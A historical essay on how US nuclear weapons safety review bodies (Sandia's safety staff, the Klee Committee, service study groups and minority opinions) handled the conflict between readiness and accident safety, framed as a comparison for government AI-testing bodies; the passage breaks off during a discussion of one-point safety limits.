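# Safety Organisations in the United States Nuclear Weapons Programme and Their Lessons for Government AI Safety Bodies

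## Why safety and readiness conflicted, and which agencies were involved

The United States has had nuclear weapons since 1945, and none has ever produced a nuclear explosion by accident. *The History of Nuclear Weapon Safety Devices* (Plummer and Greenwood, 1998) lists 32 accidents between 1950 and 1980, including bomber crashes, a mid-air collision and an explosion in a missile silo. Engineers deserve some of the credit for preventing a nuclear explosion, and luck probably played a part. From 1957 the government also had boards, departments and review panels that tried to make the weapons safe, while the armed services pressed for weapons that were ready at once and always worked. Governments have recently begun to set up bodies that test AI models before release, under similar pressure from people who want the product soon. The work of these bodies can be compared with several decades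 of experience at the nuclear organisations.

Much of the record comes from one participant, Stevens (2001), an engineer who spent nearly three decades at Sandia, the New Mexico laboratory that designs the weapons' electrical and safety parts. His history is titled *The Origins and Evolution of S2C at Sandia National Laboratories*, where S2C is shorthand for safety, security and control of use. The National Security Archive (2022), the research group that obtained the history under the Freedom of Information Act, calls his perspective valuable but notes that a complete account would need more from the Pentagon, the military commands and the headquarters of the civilian weapons agency. Stevens gives the safety engineers' version, and the services would probably tell some of the episodes differently.

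### Always and never

People in the programme used the phrase "always/never" to mean that a nuclear weapon must always work when its use is ordered and must never detonate otherwise. These requirements conflict because they depend on the same parts. In most designs, a shell of high explosive surrounds the fissile material, the uranium or plutonium that sustains the chain reaction. Electric detonators set off the explosive, which compresses the fissile material. Current must reach the detonators when the weapon's use is ordered, but safety depends on keeping current away from them until then.

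The first designers cared mostly about "always". They had fissile material for only a few bombs, so Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed them, aimed for fewer than one dud in fifty thousand, according to Stevens. The available parts, which included clock timers from household ovens and tail-warning radars from bombers, were far less reliable than that. So the designers duplicated components, down to the two bridgewires (the filaments that start the detonation) in each detonator. A second path makes a dud less likely, but it can also give a stray current another way in.

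Safety features can stop a weapon from working when it is needed. Plummer and Greenwood write that a perfect barrier around the critical parts would make a weapon perfectly safe but useless, because some energy has to get in to fire it. The designer therefore needs a device that opens the barrier on command, and that device may stick. This happened at Livermore, the second laboratory that designed nuclear parts, where a physicist designed the laboratory's first mechanical safety device in a hurry. In the oxygen-free interior of the warhead, the sliding metal surfaces had more friction than in development tests, and the spring-wound motor could not turn them. Stevens reports that weapons already in the stockpile had to be fitted with new parts, which was costly, and that the Navy was slow to forgive the laboratory.

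Safety measures also take time. The Navy long insisted on weapons with a removable part that the local commander could hold until he intended to use them. For the fleet's ballistic missiles, however, the minutes needed to reinsert the part became an intolerable delay. The Pentagon's own *History of the Custody and Deployment of Nuclear Weapons* (1978), from the Office of the Assistant to the Secretary of Defense (Atomic Energy), acknowledges that quick reaction and swift release were "not by any means compatible with the requirements for safety".

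The programme eventually dealt with the conflict by treating safety as a threshold. Under the principle Stevens gives, a design gets no extra credit for being safer than the agreed limit requires, so designs that meet the limit compete on cost, size and weight. This works if the limit is sensible and somebody checks it. In the early 1950s the programme had no limit for peacetime accidents, because the weapons of the day did not seem to need one.

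### From the separate capsule to the sealed pit

Crews kept the fissile core of an early bomb in a separate capsule and inserted it only when they prepared for a strike, often in the bomb bay after take-off. Until then, an accidental detonation of the high explosive could kill people nearby but could not cause a nuclear explosion. In 1950 a bomber crashed near Albuquerque carrying a bomb whose nuclear material was kept separate. Plummer and Greenwood call this arrangement the ultimate in nuclear detonation safety, because the weapon did not physically exist until somebody assembled it. Stevens describes the protection as "absolute, not probabilistic", except against a person who deliberately inserted the capsule without authority, and that person first had to get the capsule from a civilian custodian next door.

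Early bombs also had no power source inside them in storage. They ran on wet-cell batteries that needed charging and then lasted less than a month, so crews installed the batteries only before a mission. The services accepted the delay because they expected long warning of an attack.

Both gaps closed within a few years. The first change was a capsule that a motor could drive into the bomb on screws during flight. This gave a high degree of safety but no longer an absolute one, and the margin shrank as designers used more fissile material to get higher yields. In September 1954 Sandia committed to a new electrical system with thermal batteries, which keep indefinitely and stay inert until an electrical pulse heats them. Engineers called the result a "wooden bomb" because, in principle, a crew could store it with no more care than a piece of wood.

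The sealed-pit weapon came next, with the fissile material permanently built into the high explosive at the factory. The first was the W25 warhead for the Air Force's Genie air-defence missile, and an emergency version existed by December 1956. Stevens says the design appealed mainly because it used scarce fissile material more efficiently, while Plummer and Greenwood stress the fear of a surprise first strike, which would leave no time to assemble a weapon. The two motives are compatible, and both came from the "always" side of the conflict.

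A sealed-pit weapon with thermal batteries contains everything it needs for a nuclear explosion, even in storage and transport. Its design protects against an accidental one in two ways. First, engineers assumed that an accident would set off the high explosive at a single point, and they tried to make weapons one-point safe, so that such a detonation would give almost no nuclear yield. Second, a set of switches separates the batteries from the detonators. Nuclear weapons generally relied on this break in the electrical supply, which Stevens compares to a closed valve in a water pipe, whereas conventional bombs usually have a break in the explosive chain itself.

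Either protection could fail. A fire or a crash might defeat the switches, and specialists judged the chance of an accidental detonation starting at several points to be very small but not zero. A nuclear explosion in peacetime could now be called improbable but not impossible, so the programme had to decide how low the probability should be and who would judge whether a given weapon met that standard.

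### Who did what

Congress put nuclear weapons under civilian control with the Atomic Energy Act of 1946. The Act created the Atomic Energy Commission, run by five civilian commissioners, to develop, manufacture and keep the weapons. A Military Liaison Committee connected the Commission with the armed services, and a Joint Committee on Atomic Energy oversaw it for Congress. The Energy Research and Development Administration took over the Commission's weapons work in the mid-1970s, and the Department of Energy had replaced that agency by 1978.

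Three laboratories worked for the Commission. Los Alamos and Livermore designed the nuclear parts. *Sandia National Laboratories* (Mora 1999) recounts that Sandia began in 1945 as an engineering outpost of Los Alamos and became a separate laboratory on 1 November 1949, managed by the telephone company AT&T. Sandia was responsible for the arming, fuzing and firing systems, which make a weapon ready and set it off at the right moment, along with most of what would later count as safety equipment. It nearly lost much of this work in 1952, when the Commission and the Defense Department were quarrelling over who should design what. Stevens credits Donald Quarles, the laboratory's president, with saving Sandia by arguing that the whole electrical system should stay with the Commission. The two documents that settled the division in January 1953 did not mention safety, security or control of use.

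The armed services wrote the requirements for each weapon and wanted custody of the weapons from the start. In November 1947 General Brereton, then chairman of the Military Liaison Committee, told the Commission that forces could be ready to use the bombs only if they had "actual custody" of them. Norris Bradbury, the director of Los Alamos, argued in May 1948 that the weapons were too complex for the military to look after. General Kenneth Nichols replied for the services that men who would use a weapon in battle needed experience handling, assembling and repairing it. President Truman sided with the civilians that July.

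The military then gradually took over custody of the weapons from civilians, according to the Office of the Assistant to the Secretary of Defense (Atomic Energy). By 1950 the Commission had eleven people at Site Baker, one of its permanent storage sites, alongside about 500 military personnel. That year Truman allowed non-nuclear components to be sent to Britain, Guam and aircraft carriers. In April 1951 he approved the transfer of a small number of nuclear weapons. He had already made the decision when he called in the Commission's chairman. By 1959 the Defense Department had full custody of all weapons dispersed to service storage sites.

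Custody mattered to safety because the fissile core was in a capsule that could be kept apart from the rest of the bomb. While a civilian held the capsule, a military officer needed another agency's consent to have a working bomb. Sealed-pit weapons have the core built in, so whoever held the casing had a complete bomb. By the end of the 1950s, that was usually one of the armed services.

Plummer and Greenwood argue that keeping the laboratories under the Department of Energy puts safety on an equal footing with wartime performance. This is a reasonable defence of the arrangement, but it looks like hindsight as an explanation of why it was adopted. The Pentagon's account of the 1946 Act gives other reasons: the constitutional case for civilian control, the cooperation of scientists and the country's image abroad. When Truman refused the transfer in 1948, he cited public policy, the close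 link between custody and weapons research, the efficiency of existing custody and the world situation. Neither list includes accidental detonation. The civilian agency became a home for safety later, when sealed-pit weapons raised safety concerns.

### A customer that set requirements without paying

The services set the requirements and the Commission paid for the weapons. A service could ask for a higher yield or a lighter warhead without giving up aircraft or ships, so it had little reason to ask for less. The Commission also paid for safety devices, but these added weight, took up space or took time, which reduced the performance the service had ordered.

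The laboratories had their own reasons to go along. Sandia worked to a Directive Schedule, a list of delivery dates that the Commission derived from a stockpile plan the President approved each year. Stevens says his colleagues treated the dates as absolute. They also believed that each laboratory had to earn its place again with every weapon.

Control of the budget explains only part of the conflict, because the services resisted safety equipment when they had to pay for it as well as when they did not. Sandia designed the cockpit control box used to arm a bomber's weapons, but the services had to accept, buy and install it. In the late 1950s a Sandia-led study found two faults in the standard box, the T-249. Two simple switching operations were enough to arm a bomb, and a bomb that had somehow become armed could not be made safe again unless the crew reactivated a power switch. Sandia produced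 a better version, but the services declined to fund it. Strategic Air Command's bombers received the new box from 1958 only after a standoff, shortly after the command had put aircraft on ground alert. Making the services pay for all safety equipment would have made the trade-off clearer to them without changing their priorities.

### Safety without a body of its own

Reliability had an independent assessor before accident safety did. In 1951 Sandia began to build up a group of reliability specialists with some independence from the engineers whose work they judged. Accident safety had no comparable group, and an incident from 1952 or 1953 illustrates the effect. Stevens, then a young Army officer, watched a technician practise on a training bomb. The tester showed that battery power had arrived too early, so the technician reasonably pulled out the plug that armed the weapon. The detonator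 bridgewires fired, because pulling the plug had removed the voltage that held a vacuum tube in check. With a real weapon, hundreds of pounds of high explosive would have killed everyone in the building. A group of furious officers took the incident to the project's supervisor at Sandia, but Stevens does not know what, if anything, the designers then did to find other circuits like it.

The nearest thing to a safety forum was Sandia's Electrical Systems Coordinating Group, which started in April 1952 and lasted about four years. Sandia developed each weapon in a small, nearly autonomous project group, and it had too few electrical specialists for all of them. The coordinating group brought together the supervisors of the electrical project groups, who numbered between four and seven over the years, to share designs and avoid duplicate work. Its charter covered fuzing proposals, standard components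 and test equipment, but not safety. By August 1954 its meetings had descended into "nut and bolt problems", a phrase from the group's own records, and the members tried to reform it.

Sandia had to consider safety in 1955 because of sealed-pit designs. Donald Cotter, who led the group for the Mark 28 bomb, wanted two switches between the battery and the detonators, one at low voltage and one at high voltage, and a third that would close only when it detected that the bomb was on its way to a target. Lee Hollingsworth, who was responsible for the Mark 15 and Mark 39, thought a low-voltage switch was enough. Each man had to deliver his own weapon, they answered to different managers, and nobody present had the job of deciding between them. Both approaches went into the stockpile. Stevens adds that the difference proved important in a bomber accident in 1961.

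An episode from 1954 shows how senior management viewed a safety problem. Delfred Olson, an engineer in the Mark 15 and Mark 39 project group, was responsible for the high-voltage arm/safe switch, which holds the circuit open until someone arms the bomb. The switch was giving trouble on its way from development to production, and it had become the item most likely to make Sandia miss its delivery date. At a programme review, Robert Poole, the vice president for development, made it clear to Olson that he would not accept a delay to solve the technical problem. Stevens concludes that some loss of safety was considered acceptable to meet the date. Olson and his colleagues then corrected the fault in time to keep the weapon on schedule.

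The story rests on Olson's recollection, and the remark about trading safety for schedule is Stevens's interpretation, not a quotation from Poole. In Poole's defence, the Mark 15 was still a capsule bomb, with no fissile core inside it in peacetime, so a poor switch was less dangerous in 1954 than it would have been three years later. But the good outcome was not due to the organisation. If the repair had taken another two months, the decision would have fallen to someone whose job was to deliver on time, and Olson had no independent safety office to appeal to.

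In March 1956 Sandia moved some of this work out of the project groups. Leon Smith, one of the coordinating group's chairmen, had proposed a department to design certain critical electrical parts for every weapon, and he became manager of the new Electrical Systems Department. Its staff were still designers, but in February 1957 Quarles, by then Secretary of the Air Force, prompted the creation of a board of military officers, the first body assigned to review other people's designs for ways a weapon might detonate by accident.

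## Review groups that examined weapons before deployment

Quarles had left Sandia in July 1953. By the time he returned for a briefing in early 1957, new weapons had sealed pits, and the laboratory had turned to safety devices that worked entirely by electricity. Stevens reports that Quarles was worried about the W25, the Genie missile's warhead.

The board he prompted started work on 8 February 1957 under Field Command, the New Mexico branch of the Armed Forces Special Weapons Project, which handled nuclear weapons for all the services. People called it the Klee Committee after its senior officer, William Klee, a Navy captain who was reportedly about to retire. The officers reviewed the designs of 14 sealed-pit projects then in development, averaging about three days for each. On 25 March they issued 18 recommendations, some of which called for fundamental changes to Sandia's designs.

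Some people at Sandia accused the committee of "nit-picking" and "incredible what-iffing", but the laboratory's management took the findings seriously. Sandia spent a year on a study with Los Alamos and Livermore, calculated the chance that its electrical systems would fail dangerously, and sent the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission four reports with a plan of remedies. Donald Cotter, the engineer who had argued for extra switches in the Mark 28 bomb, was responsible for answering the committee and had also been its unofficial technical adviser. His two roles kept the exchange well informed, but they meant that the committee took advice from one of the designers whose work it was reviewing.

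In July 1957 Quarles, by then Deputy Secretary of Defense, asked the Commission to study ways of making nuclear weapons safer. Carl Carlson, who led the work at Sandia, began with past accidents and found that nobody understood them in any depth. Sandia's engineers also had no channel for learning about new ones. The chairman of a new Air Force safety panel helped Carlson analyse Air Force accidents, and the panel invited the weapons laboratories to send people with its accident teams. In 1958 the Commission and the Defense Department opened a joint centre at Sandia Base to coordinate their response to nuclear accidents.

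### The Air Force study groups

The Air Force created the Directorate of Nuclear Safety at Kirtland Air Force Base, next to Sandia, less than two months after the Klee Committee reported. Stevens calls it the first dedicated nuclear safety organisation in the country. A colonel led it, and most of its staff were officers on temporary postings. The directorate supplied the chairman for the safety study group, the panel that examined the weapons. The group's other military members were mid-ranking officers from Field Command, the command that transported the weapons, and the commands that would fly them, such as Strategic Air Command and Tactical Air Command.

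Stevens writes that the panel produced 13 study reports in its first year but conducted only three studies in 1957, so most of the reports presumably came out early in 1958. By June 1960 the panel had completed about 70 studies or reviews.

The Klee Committee had reviewed designs, whereas a study group looked at the weapon together with its aircraft or missile, the crew and their procedures. Lieutenant Colonel John Rawlings, the logistics member of the early groups, argued that hardware could not provide the very high level of safety the programme needed, and that the group also had to consider the discipline of the people who handled the weapon. Rawlings introduced the idea of a "positive measure", a specific design feature or procedure that people can point to and rely on for safety. A bare prohibition did not count, nor did an assurance that something could never happen. Stevens considers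 Rawlings's thinking crucial to the Defense Department's later practices of screening people for critical nuclear duties and forbidding anyone to perform those duties alone.

### The XW-49 warhead

In January 1958 a study group prompted a change to the design of the XW-49, a warhead for the country's first long-range missiles, although the group had not requested the change. The work had the highest national priority after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in late 1957. Robert Peurifoy, who led the electrical design at Sandia, allowed seven months for development. His team replaced the planned high-voltage arm/safe switch with a simpler one, then decided that the warhead did not need an arm/safe switch at all. They reasoned that the electrical system was inert until it received two independent arming signals, which the missile would send only in flight.

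Stevens, the project engineer, presented this argument to the study group. The members then had their secretary add a standard paragraph to the record. According to this paragraph, someone with the right knowledge and equipment could deliberately set off the XW-49, like every other warhead the group had investigated, so physical security was the main protection.

Peurifoy immediately objected to relying on guards rather than on the design. He had Stevens obtain a prototype of the flight-sensing switch that Cotter had wanted for the Mark 28. They put two of these switches in one of the warhead's arming lines, and Sandia planned to send the Air Force modification kits by August 1959. Sandia mainly wanted to protect against honest mistakes by American troops handling the warhead before it went into a missile. John Foster, later director of Livermore, recalled seeing a technician at a military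 site probe a warhead's connector with a meter, apparently without permission.

The military did not always welcome the switches. The National Security Archive recounts that Sandia's staff described them to Air Force officers as "goofproofers", and that the officers replied that they had no "goof off" personnel. The Army's objection was technical. Its Picatinny Arsenal designed the adaption kit, which connected a warhead to an Army missile and sensed the missile's motion. Sandia had proposed switches that would close as the warhead slowed down on re-entering the atmosphere. Captain Samuel Skemp, the Army's project officer, argued that any gain in safety would bring the risk that the switches would interfere with the kit at a critical moment.

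Sandia had no time for a long argument, so its engineers turned the switches around so that they responded to the acceleration of launch. They also changed the name from "trajectory sensing device" to "environmental sensing device", partly to avoid seeming to compete with the Army's equipment. Skemp's objection improved the design, at least by removing a possible cause of failure in wartime. The Army never accepted that the switches were necessary.

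The group would have settled for guards and fences. It contributed by making the designers defend their work to outsiders and by putting the weakness on record, which provoked Peurifoy into fixing it. A different project leader might have read the same paragraph and done nothing, particularly as it appeared in the review of every warhead. The Air Force panel then endorsed the switches, and Stevens says they were adopted for this reason, since Sandia had no formal authority to impose them.

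### Who had a vote

Sandia had a voting member on the Air Force panel from the first study. Delfred Olson, the engineer who had struggled with the Mark 15's switch in 1954, took the seat, and his successor, Robert Kail, signed the reports as a full member. At the end of 1957 the Air Force asked the Commission to continue taking part. Army Brigadier General Alfred Starbird, who directed the Commission's weapons work, agreed but changed the terms. The representative would now come from the Commission's Albuquerque office, with technical support from Sandia, and would assist the group without voting.

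James McRae, the president of Sandia, supported Starbird at first but later argued that Sandia should have a full vote. He made the case again in September 1958, just before he left the laboratory. Starbird refused. After a review that lasted much of 1959, the Commission and Sandia reached a settlement in February 1960. The Albuquerque official would sit on the groups and cast the Commission's vote, with Sandia's representative as his technical adviser. The two men would take a single position in the groups and refer any disagreement between them to their supervisors.

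The change gave the Commission a vote that Starbird had originally declined and removed Sandia's. The drawback was that the people who best understood the circuits could now act only through somebody else. But the change also kept a Sandia member from voting on his own laboratory's work, since Sandia had designed many of the parts under review. McRae could answer that Sandia had placed the advisers in Leon Smith's Electrical Systems Department, outside the project groups that built the weapons.

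The same concern came up in the Army. The Joint Chiefs of Staff had made each service responsible for analysing the safety of its own sealed-pit weapons, and the Army proposed to do this through subcommittees of the joint committees that already coordinated its weapon projects. The Commission's Albuquerque office objected that a committee responsible for moving a project along should not also supply the people who judged it. The Army ended up with a separate safety committee under Julian Pulley, the chairman it had originally proposed. He still held the post in 1972.

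### The 1960 directive and the safety rules

On 10 June 1960 the Defense Department issued Directive 5030.15, which extended the Air Force's practice to all the services. The Commission had helped to draft it, and both agencies treated it as a joint agreement. Its stated goal was "maximum safety consistent with operational requirements". Stevens says that people in the programme took this as favouring safety. He thinks an earlier Air Force wording favoured it even more strongly, presumably because it described safety as "required" and readiness as "desired". This reading of the 1960 text is generous, because a commander could just as easily start with the operational requirement and accept whatever level of safety was compatible with it.

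The directive required positive measures against four things:

- a nuclear yield from a weapon that had been in an accident or that a crew had jettisoned;
- deliberate arming, launching, firing or release without proper orders;
- inadvertent arming, launching, firing or release;
- inadequate security.

These standards contain no numbers. In the early years the groups considered the laboratories' probability calculations, but they later relied on judgement alone. Numerical limits developed separately. Stevens calls the security standard "largely a joke" in practice. The groups noted that a site had fences and identification badges, and left military inspectors to check whether they were adequate.

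Under the directive, a weapon system went through an initial study during development, a pre-operational review before deployment and an operational review afterwards. The groups could also hold special studies of particular problems. At the initial study, engineers such as Stevens explained the design and answered questions, and the members compared the design with the four standards. In the later reviews, members examined the completed system and its procedures. Starbird had reportedly insisted on the operational review, in which members travelled to a deployment site to see how the procedures worked there. All the members signed each study's report.

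A study group also proposed the weapon's safety rules, the approved procedures for handling and deploying it. A rule could make up for a design fault that nobody had time to correct. In 1972, for example, the Army's committee concluded unanimously that the adaption kit for the Safeguard antimissile system did not meet the accident standard. The committee had made about a hundred recommendations in four preliminary studies since 1965, and the Army had not carried out most of them. A special technical assessment then led to corrections of some faults. For those that could not be fixed on schedule, a rule prohibited crews from connecting the warhead to the kit until the missile was about to go into its silo. The rule made operations harder but allowed the system to be deployed.

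The proposed rules went to the service for approval, then to the Armed Forces Special Weapons Project (or its successor), the Joint Chiefs and the civilian weapons agency. According to Stevens, the 1960 directive required the President's approval, but in later years the Secretary of Defense approved the rules and notified the President. The service could not declare the weapon operational until the rules were approved. The study group had no veto, but its findings informed a decision that could delay deployment.

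The two agencies never agreed how much say the civilians had in that decision. The Defense Department held that it had to coordinate the rules with the Commission, while the Commission held that the rules needed its formal agreement. The Secretary of Defense could also give interim approval without the Commission's agreement when he judged that national defence required deploying the weapon.

In the early years the Commission usually checked the rules itself before it agreed to them. A small team travelled to a military base, preferably that of the first unit to receive the weapon, and watched the planned operations. Sandia's representative had a vote on this team, and the laboratory's president sent his own recommendation to the Commission's headquarters. This gave Sandia back some of the influence it had lost in the study groups. By 1968, when Stevens returned to safety work, the Commission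 had almost stopped doing these field reviews.

In 1961 a presidential memorandum settled the wider division of responsibility between the Defense Department and the Commission. In 1959, as weapons spread to forward bases abroad, the Commission's chairman had told Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy that the law should spell out who was responsible for weapons in military custody. After a visit to NATO countries in late 1960, the committee's chairman, Chet Holifield, made a similar appeal to President Kennedy. National Security Action Memorandum 51, dated 8 May 1961, gave the Defense Department immediate responsibility for identifying and resolving safety problems in custody and storage. The Commission had a continuing responsibility to take part in considering these problems, and the two agencies would refer any they could not resolve to the President.

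The memorandum satisfied the committee, and Congress did not change the law. The arrangement later became known as "dual-agency responsibility". It gave the civilians standing to object to how weapons they no longer held were handled. But because it was based on an executive document, a later administration could withdraw it without asking Congress.

### Minority opinions

Any voting member who disagreed with a study group could have a minority opinion included in its report. Sandia's advisers could not submit one themselves, so they had to persuade a voting member to sponsor it. Stevens counts about 50 minority opinions between 1960 and 1975, a little more than three a year, with more in the early years. The civilian agency's member submitted over 90 per cent of them, either at the Sandia adviser's suggestion or with the adviser's agreement. In about 30 per cent of all cases at least one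 military member joined him, most often the officer from Field Command.

These figures are a poor measure of how often civilians changed a result. Some of the minority opinions only restated old quarrels over jurisdiction. Many of the more important objections began with one or two people and won over the majority during the study, so they were not recorded as minority opinions. Three disputes over deployed or nearly deployed systems are better evidence of what a dissenter could achieve.

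The most successful case is the Polaris A-3, a submarine missile. In a 1970 review, the members from the Commission, Field Command and a Navy weapons evaluation unit jointly warned that a knowledgeable crew member might be able to tamper with the missile and launch it without authority. The Navy proposed immediate measures, and the two military members withdrew their support for the warning. The Commission's member, Richard Shay, did not think the measures were enough and continued alone.

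Shay had lost the argument within the study group, but the minority opinion gave him a reason to take the matter to the Commission's headquarters. Stevens put him in touch with Sandia's metallurgists, who helped him demonstrate physically that the protection around the launch circuits was weaker than the Navy believed. Headquarters then arranged for him to brief Carl Walske, the Pentagon's senior official for nuclear weapons. The Navy eventually had to change its hardware and procedures at a cost of millions of dollars, and Shay received a pay rise in 1974, partly for this work.

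The Army used the study process to its advantage with the Pershing II, a missile for Europe. The directive called for one initial study as soon as enough data existed. The Army's committee divided it into stages and parts, which produced five studies between 1976 and 1982, and Stevens says that the Army used them to obtain periodic "approval" during development. Picatinny Arsenal had designed the missile's arming equipment, and the arsenal's own safety group prepared the committee's technical analysis. The committee tried to ignore a separate group of safety specialists attached to the project. Stevens appointed himself adviser to the committee's civilian member and pressed the committee until it accepted the specialists' work.

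The most serious dispute concerned launch exercises. According to the National Security Archive, the Army planned exercises in which a computer would run the countdown and stop it just before launch. Stevens believed this created a risk of a deliberate, unauthorised launch, and he formally dissented. Once the problem had been defined, John Wagner, an Army captain on the project who had worked at Sandia, found the solution, a device in the missile's first stage that only a coded signal could operate. The Archive's account follows Stevens's own history, so it does not show how much weight the Army gave his dissent.

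The civilians achieved least with the B61-5, a tactical bomb that reached production in late 1977. It was the first weapon to include most of Sandia's modern safety improvements. One of the aircraft assigned to carry it, the F-4 fighter-bomber, was too old to send the bomb the electrical signals it needed after take-off. At the Air Force's request, Sandia had therefore fitted a switch that let ground crews bypass one of the bomb's two main safety components. The proposed rules required crews to set the bypass when they loaded the bomb for quick reaction alert, the practice of keeping aircraft loaded with nuclear weapons and ready for immediate take-off. The bypass would stay on throughout the alert.

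On 23 December 1977, Sandia objected that the rules would switch off the feature that protected the bomb from stray voltages in the aircraft, and that the Air Force had shown no compelling need for this. F-4s had produced stray voltages at least five times in four years, and one of these faults had operated a safety component in a bomb.

The Department of Energy, the Commission's successor, did not welcome the letter. Its headquarters told Sandia to send future comments to the Albuquerque office, which would consolidate them and try to resolve any differences first. Sandia then learned that this office had already approved interim rules without consulting it. Jack Howard, the laboratory's executive vice president, sent a strongly worded protest. In his draft he warned that the rules might end up with no civilian signature, which he called unfortunate "if not illegal". At Stevens's suggestion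 he changed this to "if not contrary to statutory intent".

The field reviews had fallen out of use, but Stevens got the department to hold one at an air base in West Germany. He chose Leon Smith, by then a director, as Sandia's voting member because he expected a disagreement within the department and wanted someone who clearly spoke for senior management. The review recommended approving the rules. Smith wrote separately that crews could meet the required alert times without setting the bypass at loading, and that it would be better to set it at the last opportunity before take-off. Sandia did not pursue the matter, partly because the F-4 was about to lose this mission.

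The decision was reasonable if the exposure was going to be short. But Sandia's case included a specific hazard, a record of recent faults and an alternative that its own expert thought would meet the military requirement, and the rules were still approved. Shay had succeeded because the Commission's headquarters passed his case to the Pentagon. In the B61-5 dispute, the civilian headquarters wanted fewer objections, so the right to disagree helped Sandia much less than it had helped Shay.

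### Panels from the operating commands

Most members of the study groups came from organisations that wanted the weapon in service. Howard explained why this was a problem in his comments on a statement of principles that Stevens had drafted. He described independence as a means of bringing in considerations that might be missed if the only judges were people responsible for fighting a war promptly. Turnover made independence harder for the military members. Stevens points out in his foreword that military postings tended to be short, while the civilian agencies could keep people on the same work for a career.

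The record of minority opinions fits this concern. The one civilian member submitted over nine-tenths of the dissents, which would be unlikely if the officers had been equally willing to dissent. But the figure does not prove that the officers were wrong or that they ignored safety. Some of the disagreements were about the civilian agency's own powers, which a member from the Commission had more reason than an officer to put on record.

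Officers also made decisions that their services cannot have liked. Rawlings, whose idea of positive measures became the basis of the directive's standards, came from a logistics command. The Air Force panel endorsed Sandia's sensing switches for the XW-49, and the Army's committee unanimously found against Safeguard when a treaty negotiation with the Soviet Union had made the system politically urgent. Their operating experience also helped, since a member who had served with a bomber unit would know whether its crews could follow a proposed rule.

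Field Command's officer was often the most valuable military member because he did not represent the command that would use the weapon, usually had technical training, and worked on the same base as Sandia's analysts. Stevens believes that only three votes really counted: the Commission's, Field Command's, and that of all the other military members together. On this view, a proposal that the Commission and Field Command both supported could lose heavily in the formal count and still be ahead by two to one. This was a participant's rule of thumb, not a requirement of the directive, but it explains why Shay's position weakened so much when Field Command withdrew from the Polaris opinion.

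Sandia also had an interest in whose designs were chosen. Its sensing switch competed with the Army's adaption kit, and in 1974 and 1975 Sandia competed with Picatinny to design the arming equipment for the Pershing II. An Army board preferred Sandia's designs for both versions of the warhead. A higher Army authority overruled the board on one of them, citing nuclear safety, an argument Stevens calls "flaky at best". Picatinny's engineers might have said much the same about some of Sandia's safety objections. Each organisation was competent to judge a design but also wanted to build it, so an outsider could not easily tell a safety argument from an attempt to win the work.

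Dissenters needed protection from the weapons laboratories as well as from the military. In 1967 the Commission was preparing Project Gasbuggy, an attempt to release natural gas with an underground nuclear explosion. Livermore wanted to remove a mechanical safety device from the explosive before lowering it down the shaft. Robert Reed, Sandia's member of the safety study, objected, and the Commission postponed the test so that the removal could take place underground. Livermore's test director attacked Reed personally and asked Howard to remove him from all safety study groups. Howard refused. Reed had a vote in this case because the Commission's own rules for test explosions gave one to each laboratory, but he also depended on his manager's support to stay in the study groups.

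Stevens ranks technical competence above independence, because a panel without an expert may never notice when it has reason to disagree. Sandia found this competence hard to maintain. All twelve people who had worked on its weapon system safety staff by 1963 came from weapon development, so they knew the designs well, but management regarded the posts as short rotations to broaden their careers. That year the laboratory started large new technical programmes, which drew staff away from safety. After the Safeguard dispute, Donald Lewis, the adviser who had helped to persuade the Army's committee, seemed burned out to Stevens, and only two people were left on the staff. Stevens took over the Army work and kept it until he retired in 1985.

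## Numerical limits on the risk of accidental detonation

By the 1960s the Defense Department usually set a limit on the probability of an accidental nuclear detonation in each weapon's "military characteristics", the document in which it told the laboratories what a new weapon had to do. The study groups judged weapons against separate standards that contained no numbers. Stevens thinks designers did not fully appreciate the threat from accidents until about 1967. By then bombers had crashed with sealed-pit weapons on board.

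### Goldsboro, Palomares and Thule

Strategic Air Command kept some of its bombers in the air with nuclear weapons, so that a surprise attack could not destroy them all on the ground. Three of these airborne alert flights ended in the best-known accidents of the 1960s.

On 24 January 1961 the right wing of a B-52 failed over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and two four-megaton Mark 39 bombs fell out as the aircraft broke up. Sandia's reports on the accident, published by the National Security Archive, describe how far each bomb got towards detonating. One bomb's parachute opened, its thermal battery started, and it went through the normal arming sequence except for the arm/safe switch, which was still set to "safe". The other bomb's parachute did not open, so its arming sequence stopped earlier, and it broke apart when it hit the ground.

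Lee Hollingsworth had thought that one switch between the battery and the detonators was enough for the Mark 39. Sandia later concluded that a single switch was all that had prevented a major catastrophe at Goldsboro. Charles Burks, a former Sandia engineer, recalled more than thirty incidents in which a switch of this kind had operated inadvertently.

In its reply to the Klee Committee, Sandia had already designed a modification that would have made the bomb respond better to such an accident. The kits were available, but the Air Force had not yet installed them. After the crash, the Mark 39 was withdrawn from deployment until the work was complete. Stevens knew of no procedure for checking that crews fitted safety modifications on time. Reviewers would have found a delay at the next operational review, but that was usually years away.

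The accident also exposed a weakness in switches that sense a weapon's motion. As Donnell notes in the Sandia paper *A Robust Approach to Nuclear Weapon Safety* (2011), a bomb experiences much the same conditions whether a crew drops it on purpose or by accident. Designers therefore needed a separate signal to show that somebody intended to use the weapon.

In January 1966 a B-52 carrying four bombs collided with its tanker while refuelling near Palomares in southern Spain, and seven of the eleven crew members died. The high explosive in two of the bombs went off on impact and scattered plutonium. The United States removed about 1,400 tons of soil and vegetation. Search teams recovered a third bomb on land and, almost three months after the collision, the fourth from the sea.

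On 21 January 1968 another B-52 crashed and burned on the ice near Thule air base in Greenland. The high explosive in its four bombs detonated, and the recovery operation took four months.

The high explosive did not detonate at Goldsboro. It did detonate in a total of six bombs at Palomares and Thule, but caused no nuclear explosion because it did not detonate in the way required for one.

### One-point safety

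A weapon's detonators normally set off the high explosive at several points almost simultaneously, so that it squeezes the fissile material evenly. If the explosion starts at a single point, it pushes unevenly and tends to blow the material apart before much fission can happen. The amount of fission depends on the design. Los Alamos later calculated that some of its Mark 4 bombs, which entered the stockpile in 1949, would have been much more likely to give a nuclear yield than modern limits allow. They were capsule bombs, so the weakness did not matter in storage.

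The 1963 requirement was that the nuclear yield should not exceed the equivalent of four pounds of high explosive if the weapon's own explosive went off by any means other than the normal firing signals. It set no maximum probability of exceeding that yield, although people generally understood the limit to be one in a million.

In about 1967 the laboratories discovered that they had been interpreting the one-in-a-million limit differently. In one design, a detonation that started at a particular point on the explosive had about a one in 1,000 chance of producing a nuclear yield. A defender of the design could argue that an accident was unlikely to set off the explosive at exactly that point. If the chance of this was also one in 1,000, the combined probability was one in a million and the weapon met the limit.

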